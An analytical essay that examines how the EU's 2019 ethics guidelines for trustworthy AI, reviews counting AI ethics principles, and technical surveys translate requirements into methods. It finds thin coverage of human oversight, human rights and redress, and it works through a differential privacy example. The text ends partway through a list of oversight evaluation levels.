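# Surveys of trustworthy AI: how they turn EU principles into system requirements, and what they leave out

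## What the EU guidelines require

Trustworthy AI is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The term became common largely through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent group of experts wrote for the Commission and presented on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for AI systems, and researchers have since written many surveys that match these requirements to algorithms, metrics and engineering methods. These technical surveys cover robustness, fairness and privacy in great detail, but they have much less on human oversight, human rights and redress, which is how people harmed by a system can obtain a remedy. This imbalance may originate in the surveys, or it may already exist in the guidelines.

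### Who wrote them

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy recommendations for EU institutions and governments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's 52 members came from 28 countries and included ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists, engineers, and people from industry, consumer organisations and trade unions. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. No member did so, although a note on the first page of the guidelines says that not every member agrees with every statement.

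The group had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it, and it met nine times. The draft appeared on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments. Many commenters complained that it did not separate ethics from law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. In response, the group appointed a small legal task force. The draft had divided trustworthy AI into two components, one covering fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles and the other covering technical robustness. The final text splits the first into lawful AI and ethical AI and keeps robustness as the third. Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs.

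The framework shrank as well. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) the group had five principles and ten requirements, and human oversight was a separate requirement under the heading of governing AI autonomy. The final version has four principles and seven requirements, and oversight shares its place with human agency and fundamental rights. The principle that disappeared was beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the most controversial points in the group's discussions. (The longest argument was over artificial general intelligence, and it went on until the last hour of the last meeting.)

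Smuha also explains why the guidelines are based on fundamental rights. The members had little shared vocabulary, and even the word "bias" meant different things to a computer scientist and an ethicist. Framing the document around fundamental rights was an important step towards common ground, since human rights are among the more plausible candidates for values shared across cultures. This is a good reason to start from rights, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can build systems from them.

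### From rights to requirements

The group drew its rights from the EU treaties, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. It sorted those most relevant to AI into five families: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as the rights to vote and to good administration. It derived four ethical principles from these rights.

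Respect for human autonomy, which the group ties to the Charter's articles on dignity and liberty, means that people who interact with AI must keep full and effective self-determination. Systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them without justification, and humans should retain oversight of the systems' work. Prevention of harm rests on the right to physical and mental integrity. It covers technical safety, malicious use, and situations where one side has more power or information than the other, as an employer does over an employee. Fairness has a substantive part, which covers discrimination and the distribution of benefits and burdens, and a procedural part, which covers people's ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Explicability requires open communication about what a system can do and, as far as possible, decisions that can be explained to the people they affect.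 The group links this principle to the Charter's article on effective remedies and fair trial, because a person cannot easily challenge a decision without knowing how it was made.

The principles can conflict. The expert group's example is predictive policing, which might reduce crime through surveillance that intrudes on liberty and privacy. The group concedes that the principles "remain abstract ethical prescriptions" and that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right answer from them alone. It asks practitioners to approach such conflicts through reasoned, evidence-based reflection, but holds that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the group says nobody should go ahead with the system in that form.

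The seven requirements are meant to bring the principles closer to practice. The group lists sub-elements for each requirement and names the principle or principles most closely tied to it.

| Requirement | Closest principle | Sub-elements |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility |
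| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Privacy and data protection; quality and integrity of data; access to data |
| Transparency | Explicability | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Sustainability; social impact; society and democracy |
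| Accountability | Fairness | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impacts; trade-offs; redress |

None of these is yet a specification, which is a statement precise enough for an engineer to build to and a tester to check, usually with a measure and a threshold, but some are much closer than others. Under accuracy, the group asks that a system indicate how likely errors are when it can't avoid occasional wrong predictions. An engineer can turn this into a confidence score and measure how well the scores match the actual error rate; only the acceptable margin is missing. Under fallback plans, the group comes close to a design instruction when it suggests that a system in trouble might switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or ask for a human operator before it continues.

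The guidelines devote three sentences to redress. When a system has an unjust adverse impact, accessible mechanisms should ensure adequate redress, with particular attention to vulnerable people. The group does not specify who should hear a complaint, how quickly, or what a successful complainant should receive. These questions are more about institutions than software, and the guidelines offer little to anyone looking for a method to implement.

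### Human oversight

Within human agency and oversight, the group distinguishes three arrangements by which people can oversee a system.

- Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a particular situation.

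The experts say that human-in-the-loop, which means human intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, a person who approved every decision of a spam filter would be reading all the mail. Human-in-command is by far the broadest of the three. It can include deciding not to use AI at all, setting how much discretion staff keep while they use it, or guaranteeing that they can override its output. Most of these are choices an organisation makes about its own work, and changing the model would not achieve them.

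All three definitions concern capability. Under this wording, a hospital that lets its nurses override a triage score has provided a form of oversight, whether or not the nurses notice wrong scores or have time to act on them. The human-on-the-loop definition, read literally, is weaker still, because it calls for intervention only during the design cycle and for monitoring once the system is running.

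The group makes the degree of oversight depend on the area of application and the potential risk, rather than assigning an arrangement to each type of system. Other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. The group does not specify how much extra testing would make up for a lost opportunity to intervene. It adds that public enforcers, who work for neither the developer nor the user of the system, must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate.

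Under the sub-element of human agency, users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. The group treats one existing legal right as central here, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

### Where human rights appear

The group derives all four principles from human rights, and it also lists human rights as one part of a single requirement, alongside human agency and human oversight.

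The demand is fairly concrete in that lower position. If a system might harm fundamental rights, its makers should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before development begins. They should ask whether they can reduce the risks or justify them as necessary in a democratic society to respect others' rights and freedoms. They should also give outsiders ways to report possible infringements.

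Necessity in a democratic society is a legal test, familiar from European human rights cases, but the expert group expressly leaves guidance on legal compliance out of the guidelines. The group gives fundamental rights two meanings. They are enforceable law, which belongs to lawful AI, and the group assumes that practitioners already obey it. They are also moral entitlements of every human being, which belong to ethical AI, and the guidelines do cover that. Smuha presents the distinction as a correction, made after the consultation so that nobody could mistake voluntary ethics for a substitute for regulation. It was probably the right correction for that problem, but it leaves a development team that follows the guidelines to the letter without help in deciding when interference with rights is justified.

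The fundamental rights to privacy and non-discrimination each have a requirement largely to themselves. These are also the rights for which computer scientists had already developed measures by 2019. Rights such as freedom of assembly, good administration or a fair trial have no comparable requirement. A survey author who uses the seven requirements as chapter headings will therefore find some rights under familiar technical names, and the rest under one sub-heading, where the guidelines call for an assessment.

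### Methods for meeting the requirements

The group then turns to implementation and describes five technical methods, noting that they vary in maturity.

The most ambitious method concerns the system's architecture. Developers should translate the requirements into procedures, or constraints on procedures, and build them into the system's design. They can write a "white list" of behaviours or states that the system must always follow and a "black list" of those it must never enter, and a separate process can monitor compliance while the system runs. For systems that learn and adapt, the group describes a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The system has to recognise everything in its environment that is relevant to the requirements, consider only plans that satisfy them, and keep its behaviour within them when it acts. This scheme works only if someone can say in advance which states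 are forbidden. That seems feasible for a robot arm near a worker but is much harder for unfair loan refusals, since the same refusal may be fair for one applicant and unfair for another.

The group uses the term "values by design" for methods that explicitly link abstract principles to particular implementation decisions. Privacy by design and security by design were existing models for this approach. A company should identify the norms that apply to its system at the outset and build compliance in, including a fail-safe shutdown and the ability to resume operation afterwards. The group presents this step from principle to system as a goal but does not lay out a procedure for making the links.

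Explanation methods address the opacity of neural networks, in which small changes in the input can produce large changes in interpretation, so a system may mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Testing and validation should begin early, continue through deployment and cover the whole system as well as the model. The experts recommend several metrics, a diverse group of testers, and "red teams" that try to break the system. Quality-of-service indicators give a baseline idea of whether developers had safety and security in mind. They include measures of how an algorithm was trained and tested, and ordinary software metrics such as performance, usability and reliability.

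The guidelines also list eight non-technical methods: regulation, codes of conduct, standardisation, certification, governance frameworks that establish accountability, education, stakeholder participation, and diverse design teams. For governance, for example, the group suggests that an organisation appoint a person in charge of AI ethics or set up an ethics board. Certification would let outside bodies attest to the public that a system is transparent, accountable and fair, though the group says a certificate can never replace responsibility.

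Technical methods can support oversight, through a shutdown function or an explanation that an operator can read, but none of the five listed in the guidelines can carry out a rights impact assessment or decide a complaint. An organisation needs non-technical methods for those tasks. A survey that covers only technical methods will therefore omit much of human-in-command, most of the rights sub-element and nearly all of redress, even if its author has misread nothing.

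### The assessment list and the AI Act

The most concrete part of the guidelines is a list of questions for practitioners. The questions on oversight cover what level of human control suits the system, who exercises that control, when that person can intervene, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The questions on rights cover whether the organisation carried out an impact assessment and documented the trade-offs it made. The list doesn't define what counts as an adequate answer, so a team can answer every question truthfully and still not know whether its arrangements are good enough.

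The experts had doubts about releasing the assessment list. According to Smuha, they had planned to test it on a few use cases first but ran out of time, so they proposed a public pilot. They had agreed on requirements for all AI systems, but did not think one way of implementing them would suit every context. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the European Commission collected feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The revised questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed in July 2020.

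The guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, is binding. It prohibits some practices and sets duties for others according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Recital 27 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the guidelines' seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". Recital 165, available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, encourages providers and, where appropriate, deployers of all AI systems to voluntarily adopt further requirements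 inspired by the guidelines.

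## Reviews that compare lists of principles

The EU guidelines were one of many lists of AI principles. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 sets of principles and recommendations from 37 countries, including 61 sets from 2018. That many documents are hard to compare by reading them side by side, so researchers tag each relevant passage with a short label, or code, for the idea in it. They then group similar codes under a principle, such as fairness, and count how many documents contain a passage under that principle.

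These reviews compare the guidelines that came before the technical surveys. Their counts suggest that the guidelines asked for human oversight often enough to give the surveys something to work from. The reviewers' categories make it hard to tell whether the same is true of human rights.

### The count of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out one of the first large reviews. No database of ethics guidelines existed, so they searched four websites that collect links, ran Google searches and followed up the references in what they found. When they stopped on 23 April 2019, they had 84 documents, including the EU guidelines published two weeks earlier. One researcher tagged the texts with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 codes into 13 categories, then merged the categories into 11.

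Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) appeared less often.

The groupings matter as much as the numbers. Jobin and colleagues' category of justice and fairness includes equality, non-discrimination and accessibility, but also remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. A document that asks only for a complaints procedure therefore adds one to the fairness count. Because the table doesn't list redress separately, a reader who sees "68 of 84" can't tell how many documents call for less biased data and how many call for a way to appeal decisions.

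Human control has no category either. The codes under freedom and autonomy include consent, choice and self-determination, but not oversight. The three researchers mention oversight only as a means to other ends, such as transparency or the prevention of harm. They mention human rights mainly when discussing dignity, a term they found undefined in the guidelines.

They looked at how the documents propose to put principles into practice, but did not score documents on it. They found that the proposals differ widely and sometimes conflict. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but giving people more control over their data may lead them to withhold it. They also found that proposals for technical ways to achieve transparency came mostly from the private sector, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits.

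### Three more counts

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from a project Jessica Fjeld led at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all the documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values ranked last, but each still appeared in 69% of the documents, so the low rank of human control is a poor reason to think that guideline writers had forgotten it.

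Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines that he judged important in the international debate. He marked a document as covering an issue only if it gave the issue at least a paragraph, though he relaxed this rule for very short documents. Privacy and fairness received 18 marks each, accountability 17, and transparency and safety 16 each. Human oversight, which he grouped with control and auditing, received 12, and human autonomy, counted separately, received 7. A mark counts the same whether it comes from Microsoft's 75-word principles or an engineering association's report of about 108,000 words.

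The result can also depend on which version of a document the reviewer reads. The 2019 preprint of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* does not mark the EU guidelines as covering the common good, sustainability and well-being, although societal and environmental well-being is one of their seven requirements. Hagendorff dates the EU document to 2018, so he may have coded the December draft, which had a different list.

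Hagendorff also recorded whether each guideline contained notes on technical implementation. Only two did, a report on the malicious use of AI and the EU guidelines, which had "very few". He argues that the issues mentioned most often are those for which technical fixes exist or seem within reach, since privacy, fairness and accountability are among the easiest to express in mathematics. This would help explain why the same subjects dominate the technical surveys, but his table only partly supports it. The common good, sustainability and well-being together received 16 marks, as many as safety, although the common good has no technical fix. Explainability, which has a large technical literature, received 10, fewer than oversight. Since the guidelines often mention oversight, there must be another reason why technical surveys rarely cover it.

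Corrêa and colleagues wanted a larger sample than the earlier reviews had used. They took most of their 200 documents from two public inventories and worked in five languages. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one member then checked the entire set. They kept a principle only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit under another, which left 17. The five most common resembled those of the earlier reviews and included a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, found in 78% of the documents.

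This review has the clearest measure of practical implementation. It classed a document as practical if it offered a tool for applying principles, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or an algorithm for reducing bias. Only 2% of the sample, about four documents, qualified, even though a questionnaire was enough.

Their larger categories combine different ideas. Dignity and human rights share a category because the documents sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, while children's rights and labour rights each have their own. Human control falls under "freedom/autonomy/democratic values/technological sovereignty", which covers both the autonomy of human decision-making and a nation's technological self-sufficiency. A government document calling for a domestic AI industry and a hospital document calling for doctors to be able to overrule an AI diagnosis could therefore both count towards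 this category.

| Review | Documents | Human control | Human rights | Sustainability | Practical implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | No category; freedom and autonomy: 34 | No category; dignity: 13 | 14 | Discussed, but documents not scored |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 69% | No theme of that name; promotion of human values: 69% | No theme of that name | Gap between principles and application noted |
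| Hagendorff | 22 | Oversight, control and auditing: 12; human autonomy: 7 | No row; employment and worker rights: 9 | With common good and well-being: 16; hidden costs such as energy and low-paid labelling work: 2 | Technical notes in 2 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Part of freedom and autonomy | Merged with dignity | Among the least mentioned | 2% |

The figures for sustainability suggest how much the choice of categories affects the results. The count of 84 documents lists sustainability separately and finds it in 17% of them. Hagendorff's count combines it with the common good and well-being, and finds that category in 73% of documents. The samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

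### Two documents that both score for fairness

Corrêa and colleagues recorded the wording behind each score, so readers can trace a code back to its sources. In a policy paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, fairness means that AI provides "socio-economic opportunities for all". In a set of principles from New Zealand's AI Forum, it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm" people. Each definition adds one to the team's total for justice, equity, fairness and non-discrimination.

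Suppose a bank wants its credit-scoring system to satisfy both definitions. Under the New Zealand definition, its engineers could use the bank's existing records of loan applicants to measure whether the system wrongly refuses some groups more often than others, though they would still have to decide which errors count as unjust. Under the Internet Society's definition, the bank might pass that check and still fail, because people who can't get credit anywhere may never have applied. To find out, the bank would have to study people who are not in its data, and fixing the problem might take a business decision, such as offering a different kind of loan.

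Privacy has the same problem, because documents that endorse it can treat consent differently. Fjeld's team compared two such documents, a Chinese white paper on AI standards that allows for collecting more information than people have consented to share, and an Indian discussion paper that calls for mass public awareness so that people can give effective consent.

A count of this kind can show which words recur, in which sectors and regions, and whether they become more common over time, but not whether two authors mean the same thing by a word or whether an engineer could build a system to either meaning. Answering those questions requires reading the definitions and asking what would count as meeting them. The reviewers knew this. Jobin and colleagues describe divergence over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them. In *An exploratory qualitative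 analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, Franzke (2022) read 70 documents qualitatively because earlier work had been mostly quantitative. Later authors still tend to repeat the totals rather than the caveats, which are harder to cite.

### A review of the reviews

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, by Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), compares ten earlier reviews, including the four above. The most recent of the ten, by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), covers 93 articles on the ethical auditing of AI. Laine's team grouped 54 ethical terms into eight principles, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them.

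Papademas and colleagues list the dominant principles in each of ten reviews, and much has been left out by this stage. They name human control for only one review, Fjeld's, and autonomy for three others. Sustainability appears once, in a review that used it as a predetermined category, and human rights do not appear.

The team then matches the most frequent principles to the seven EU requirements.

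| EU requirement | Matching principle in the reviews |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human control of technology; autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety; security; non-maleficence |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency; explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness; justice |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Humanity; beneficence; sustainability |
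| Accountability | Accountability; explicability |

Papademas and colleagues consider this close alignment noteworthy, but it is less impressive than it looks because at least two of the ten reviews included the EU guidelines among the documents they counted. The ten samples also overlap, so a well-known document can be counted several times. The team selects the seven most frequent principles and says that one of them, responsibility, has no EU counterpart, yet the table still has seven matches, which makes eight principles in all. The most serious loss is in the first row, where neither principle in the right-hand column covers the fundamental rights that belong to that requirement.

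The team's larger aim is to make assessments of trustworthiness less subjective than self-assessment questionnaires such as ALTAI. Its proposal borrows two algorithms for ranking web pages. An assessor draws a system as a network in which each requirement connects to its sub-elements, and each sub-element connects to the parts of the system that bear on it. The links can run from requirements down to components or in the opposite direction. PageRank, the first algorithm, gives a high score to any node that other important nodes link to:

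PR(p) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of nodes, the sum covers every node q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links leaving q. The factor α, typically 0.85, sets how much weight the links have. TrustRank, the second algorithm, replaces the first term with (1 − α) × S(p), where S(p) is 1 if a person has marked the node as trusted and 0 if not, so trust spreads outward from the marked nodes. The team rescales each set of scores to add up to 1, then compares the two sets. A component with a high PageRank and a low TrustRank is central to the system but poorly connected to anything trusted, so engineers should monitor it. A component with high scores on both is central and trustworthy.

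Papademas and colleagues tried this on two invented systems, one for robustness and one for transparency. In the transparency system, the scores depended heavily on the judgment of the person marking the nodes. When they marked the sub-elements as trusted, traceability scored 0.48 and explainability 0.26. When they marked three components of the same system instead, traceability fell to 0.11 and explainability scored 0.27, reversing their order.

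The team admits that choosing trusted nodes involves subjective judgment, that it lacked detailed data on real systems, and that a network of connections can't capture everything that makes a system trustworthy. A more basic problem is that the calculation uses no error rates, test results or complaints, so the scores describe only the assessor's diagram. The team also didn't try the method on human oversight, which would require representing a tired operator or an understaffed appeals office as a node.

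### Agreement on terms as a first step

The reviewers can reasonably argue that someone had to sort out the vocabulary first. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls that new sets of principles seemed to arrive every other day in early 2018. She recognised recurring words but couldn't tell how similar the documents were, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick". *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* describes how practitioners struggle to work out from scattered guidelines which ethical issues they should be aware of, and a short list of common principles does help with that.

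This defence works well for the reviews of 2019 and 2020 but is weaker for later ones, because Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the largest earlier sample and found much the same principles at the top. Their record of definitions is probably more useful to an engineer than their ranking. For human oversight, it would be more useful to count the documents that specify who may stop a system, what that person needs to know, and how quickly they must be able to act.

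## Surveys that match requirements to technical methods

Technical surveys go beyond counting principles and match requirements to technical methods. Engineers can learn a lot from them about protecting training data and defending models against attack, but what they learn about arranging human oversight is mostly terminology.

### Which requirements the surveys keep

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, start from the guidelines' four principles and choose six dimensions that researchers have "extensively studied": safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. Human agency and oversight is the only EU requirement without its own chapter. The team considers it as important as the other six but leaves it to one paragraph in a closing chapter on future directions, because it has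 "limited literature, especially for computational methods". Counting mentions would therefore suggest that the survey covers all seven requirements, but the team says it covers six.

Several of the six also have narrower names than the EU requirements behind them. Societal and environmental well-being becomes environmental well-being, which leaves out the effects of AI on society and democracy. The chapter is about energy: how to shrink models, design efficient chips and estimate the carbon emissions of training. Transparency becomes explainability, which doesn't include telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The team defines fairness as avoiding unfair bias toward groups or individuals, which excludes accessibility and stakeholder participation. The remaining topics are mostly ones researchers could already measure. Liu and colleagues can report that training the language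 model BERT emits about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as a round-trip flight across America, but nobody has a comparable figure for harm to democracy.

Eight authors at the Chinese online retailer JD.com wrote a second survey with the main title *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in a journal in 2023. It follows the life of a product, from data preparation through algorithm design, development and deployment to management. It covers eight aspects of trustworthiness: robustness, generalisation (accuracy on data the model has not seen), explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. Robustness, generalisation and reproducibility belong to a single EU requirement, technical robustness and safety. The eight aspects do not include human oversight or societal well-being.

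*Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2023) keeps all seven requirements under their EU names and discusses what each one means, why it matters and how developers can meet it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) keeps six and puts human agency and oversight first. It treats societal and environmental well-being as one of several general concerns underlying the other six.

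Kowald's team also argues that overviews such as the one by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues concentrate on definitions and neglect evaluation. It says other reviews, including those by Li and colleagues and by Kaur, Uslu and Rittichier (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2022), favour technical requirements such as robustness and privacy. The criticism may be a little unfair to Kaur and colleagues, who also discuss how users and society can help make systems more acceptable, and how developers can validate and verify them.

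The table below compares the four surveys that discuss the requirements one by one. "Method with metric" means the survey describes a method and some way to measure the result. "Method named" means it names or describes a method but gives no measure, and "definition only" means it explains the requirement but gives no method. Repeating the guidelines' three arrangements for oversight counts as a definition. Close cases get the lower mark.

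| EU requirement | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | Kowald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Definition only | Method named | Method named | Method named |
| Technical robustness and safety | Method with metric | Method with metric | Method named, with a six-level scale | Method with metric |
| Privacy and data governance | Method with metric | Method with metric | Method named | Method with metric |
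| Transparency | Method named | Method with metric | Method named | Method named |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Method with metric | Method with metric | Method named | Method with metric |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Method with metric, for energy use only | Absent | Method named | Absent |
| Accountability | Method named | Method named | Method named | Method named |

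Oversight and accountability are the only rows in the table that list no metrics, so a team working on oversight would have to devise its own. For fairness, which has many metrics, Kowald and colleagues point to an overview of the 20 most prominent definitions. They warn that a system usually can't satisfy all of them at once, so a team has to choose among them.

The length of the discussion varies even more than the marks suggest. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write about 300 words on how to achieve human agency and oversight and about 1,400 on how to achieve robustness and safety. The longer passage includes a six-level scale. A system at level 0 has only the robustness that ordinary training gives it. At level 1 it copes with changes in the data, such as customers whose habits shift. At level 2 it withstands one kind of risk, such as inputs that an attacker has altered, and at level 3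 it withstands several. Level 4 covers all known risks, and level 5 adds human values and user feedback.

For oversight, the same team restates the guidelines' three arrangements and adds that methods so far are "largely domain-specific", since the right interface depends on the supervisor's background and the system's design. This is probably true, but it gives a hospital or a bank no starting point. The robustness scale is also incomplete, because the team sets no threshold for any level. A developer and a customer can still use it to argue about whether a product is at level 2 or level 3, but they have no similar scale for oversight.

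Kowald and colleagues searched the Scopus database separately for each requirement, screened the 100 most relevant abstracts each time, and followed up references to fill gaps. They selected 183 publications: 47 on transparency, 37 on privacy and security, 35 on fairness, 23 on accountability, 21 on robustness and accuracy, and 20 on human agency and oversight. These totals reflect the team's selection more than the size of each field, because the team screened the same number of abstracts for each requirement and excluded highly specialised work. The team selected almost as many publications on oversight as on robustness, but of these two requirements, it found established metrics only for robustness.

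### Privacy, from principle to number

The guidelines derive the privacy requirement from the principle of prevention of harm, which is too general to guide system design. The survey by Liu and colleagues makes the requirement more specific by describing ways a model can leak information. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker sees only a model's outputs and tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Models often respond a little differently to records they were trained on, and the attacker trains a second model to recognise the difference. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, confirming that it includes someone's record would reveal that the person had been a patient there.

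The next step is a definition that limits this kind of leak. Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means the algorithm would publish any given output with nearly the same probability if any one person's record were different. The parameter ε (epsilon) controls how close the two probabilities are, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. When both are 0, the probabilities are equal, so the output reveals nothing about anyone but is useless as a description of the data. Liu and colleagues define the privacy loss of an output as the natural logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and explain that this loss stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

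Several methods satisfy the definition. One that the team lists, random response, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 employees whether they have ever taken medicine from its stores, and 100 of them have. Each employee flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

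An employee who took medicine will say "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who didn't will say it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ = 0. The hospital should expect 75 "yes" answers from the 100 who took something and 225 from the other 900, for a total of 300. If all 1,000 employees were innocent, it would expect about 250. Each guilty employee adds half a "yes" on average, so the hospital doubles the excess of 50 to get the right total of 100. This estimate will typically be off by about 27 due to chance.

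Individual employees also have some protection. A manager who knew the overall rate before the survey would assume a 10% chance that a given employee took medicine. After seeing that employee's "yes", the manager should raise it to 25%, because three out of four people who say "yes" are innocent. With weighted coins, the hospital can choose other values of ε.

| ε | Chance that a recorded answer is true | Probability of guilt after a "yes" | Typical error in the estimate of 100 |
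|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 316 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% | 27 |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 7 |

At ε = 0.1 employees are very safe, but the hospital learns almost nothing. At ε = 3 the hospital gets a good estimate, but a "yes" becomes strong evidence against the person who gave it. The right value can't be derived mathematically, and Liu and colleagues ask only for parameters that are "sufficiently small". Their account is therefore not a full specification, because it provides a measure without setting a threshold.

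A measure is still very useful. Managers, staff representatives and a regulator can debate whether ε should be 1 or 3, and a programmer can implement the value they agree on. A tester can then attack the finished model and see how often the attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues list software libraries for differential privacy, including Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy. Li and colleagues define the technique the same way, more briefly, and mention that Apple has used it on its users' data. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues explain that adding noise hides individuals but reduces accuracy. They leave out ε, so their readers don't learn how to set this trade-off.

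Differential privacy covers only part of the requirement. The hospital's employees might object to being asked at all, or to the use of the results in pay negotiations, and no value of ε would address either objection.

### The same steps for oversight

Oversight rests on the principle of respect for human autonomy. A survey could describe failures of oversight precisely enough to count them, just as one can describe a privacy leak. For instance, a supervisor might overlook a wrong output or notice it too late to act. The four surveys don't define such failures, and go straight from the requirement to arrangements for meeting it.

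The surveys largely repeat the three human oversight arrangements in the EU guidelines. Liu and colleagues name them in one sentence and call them governance strategies. Kowald and colleagues give an example of each and add a fourth, human-out-of-the-loop, for systems that run without human involvement, such as fully automated sections of a car assembly line. Their example of human-in-the-loop is a physician who reviews the diagnoses an AI system suggests and decides on treatment. Their example of human-on-the-loop is a remote operator who monitors a self-driving vehicle and intervenes only in an emergency. This second example improves on the guidelines' definition by allowing for emergency intervention, but with two definitions in use, a team can claim to have a human on the loop whether or not anyone can intervene in an emergency.

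The closest thing to an engineering treatment of human intervention is one paragraph in the deployment chapter by Li and colleagues. They describe it as a way to compensate for a system's limited performance. In driver assistance, for example, the software does the low-level driving while the human makes the high-level decisions. They add that a driver's actions can also serve as training data, and that good design should minimise human effort and make the best use of it. Their overview chart lists human intervention under every aspect of trustworthiness, but they treat it mainly as a way to make the product work better. By that standard, a company would succeed if it improved its software until it rarely needed intervention and then removed the supervisor, even though people subject to the system might still want somebody in charge.

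Of the four surveys, only the one by Kowald and colleagues tries to explain how to evaluate oversight. It proposes four levels, each dependent on the one before.

- AI literacy: whether the people involved know enough about AI, which an assessor can check through competency tests, certificates or the training on offer.
- System understandability: whether the system makes clear how it works and what effect a user's actions will have.
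- Human oversight: whether people are in fact involved as intended, "reasonably and in an engaged manner".
- Human agency: whether people remain in control of important parts of their lives, which the team considers probably the hardest to verify.

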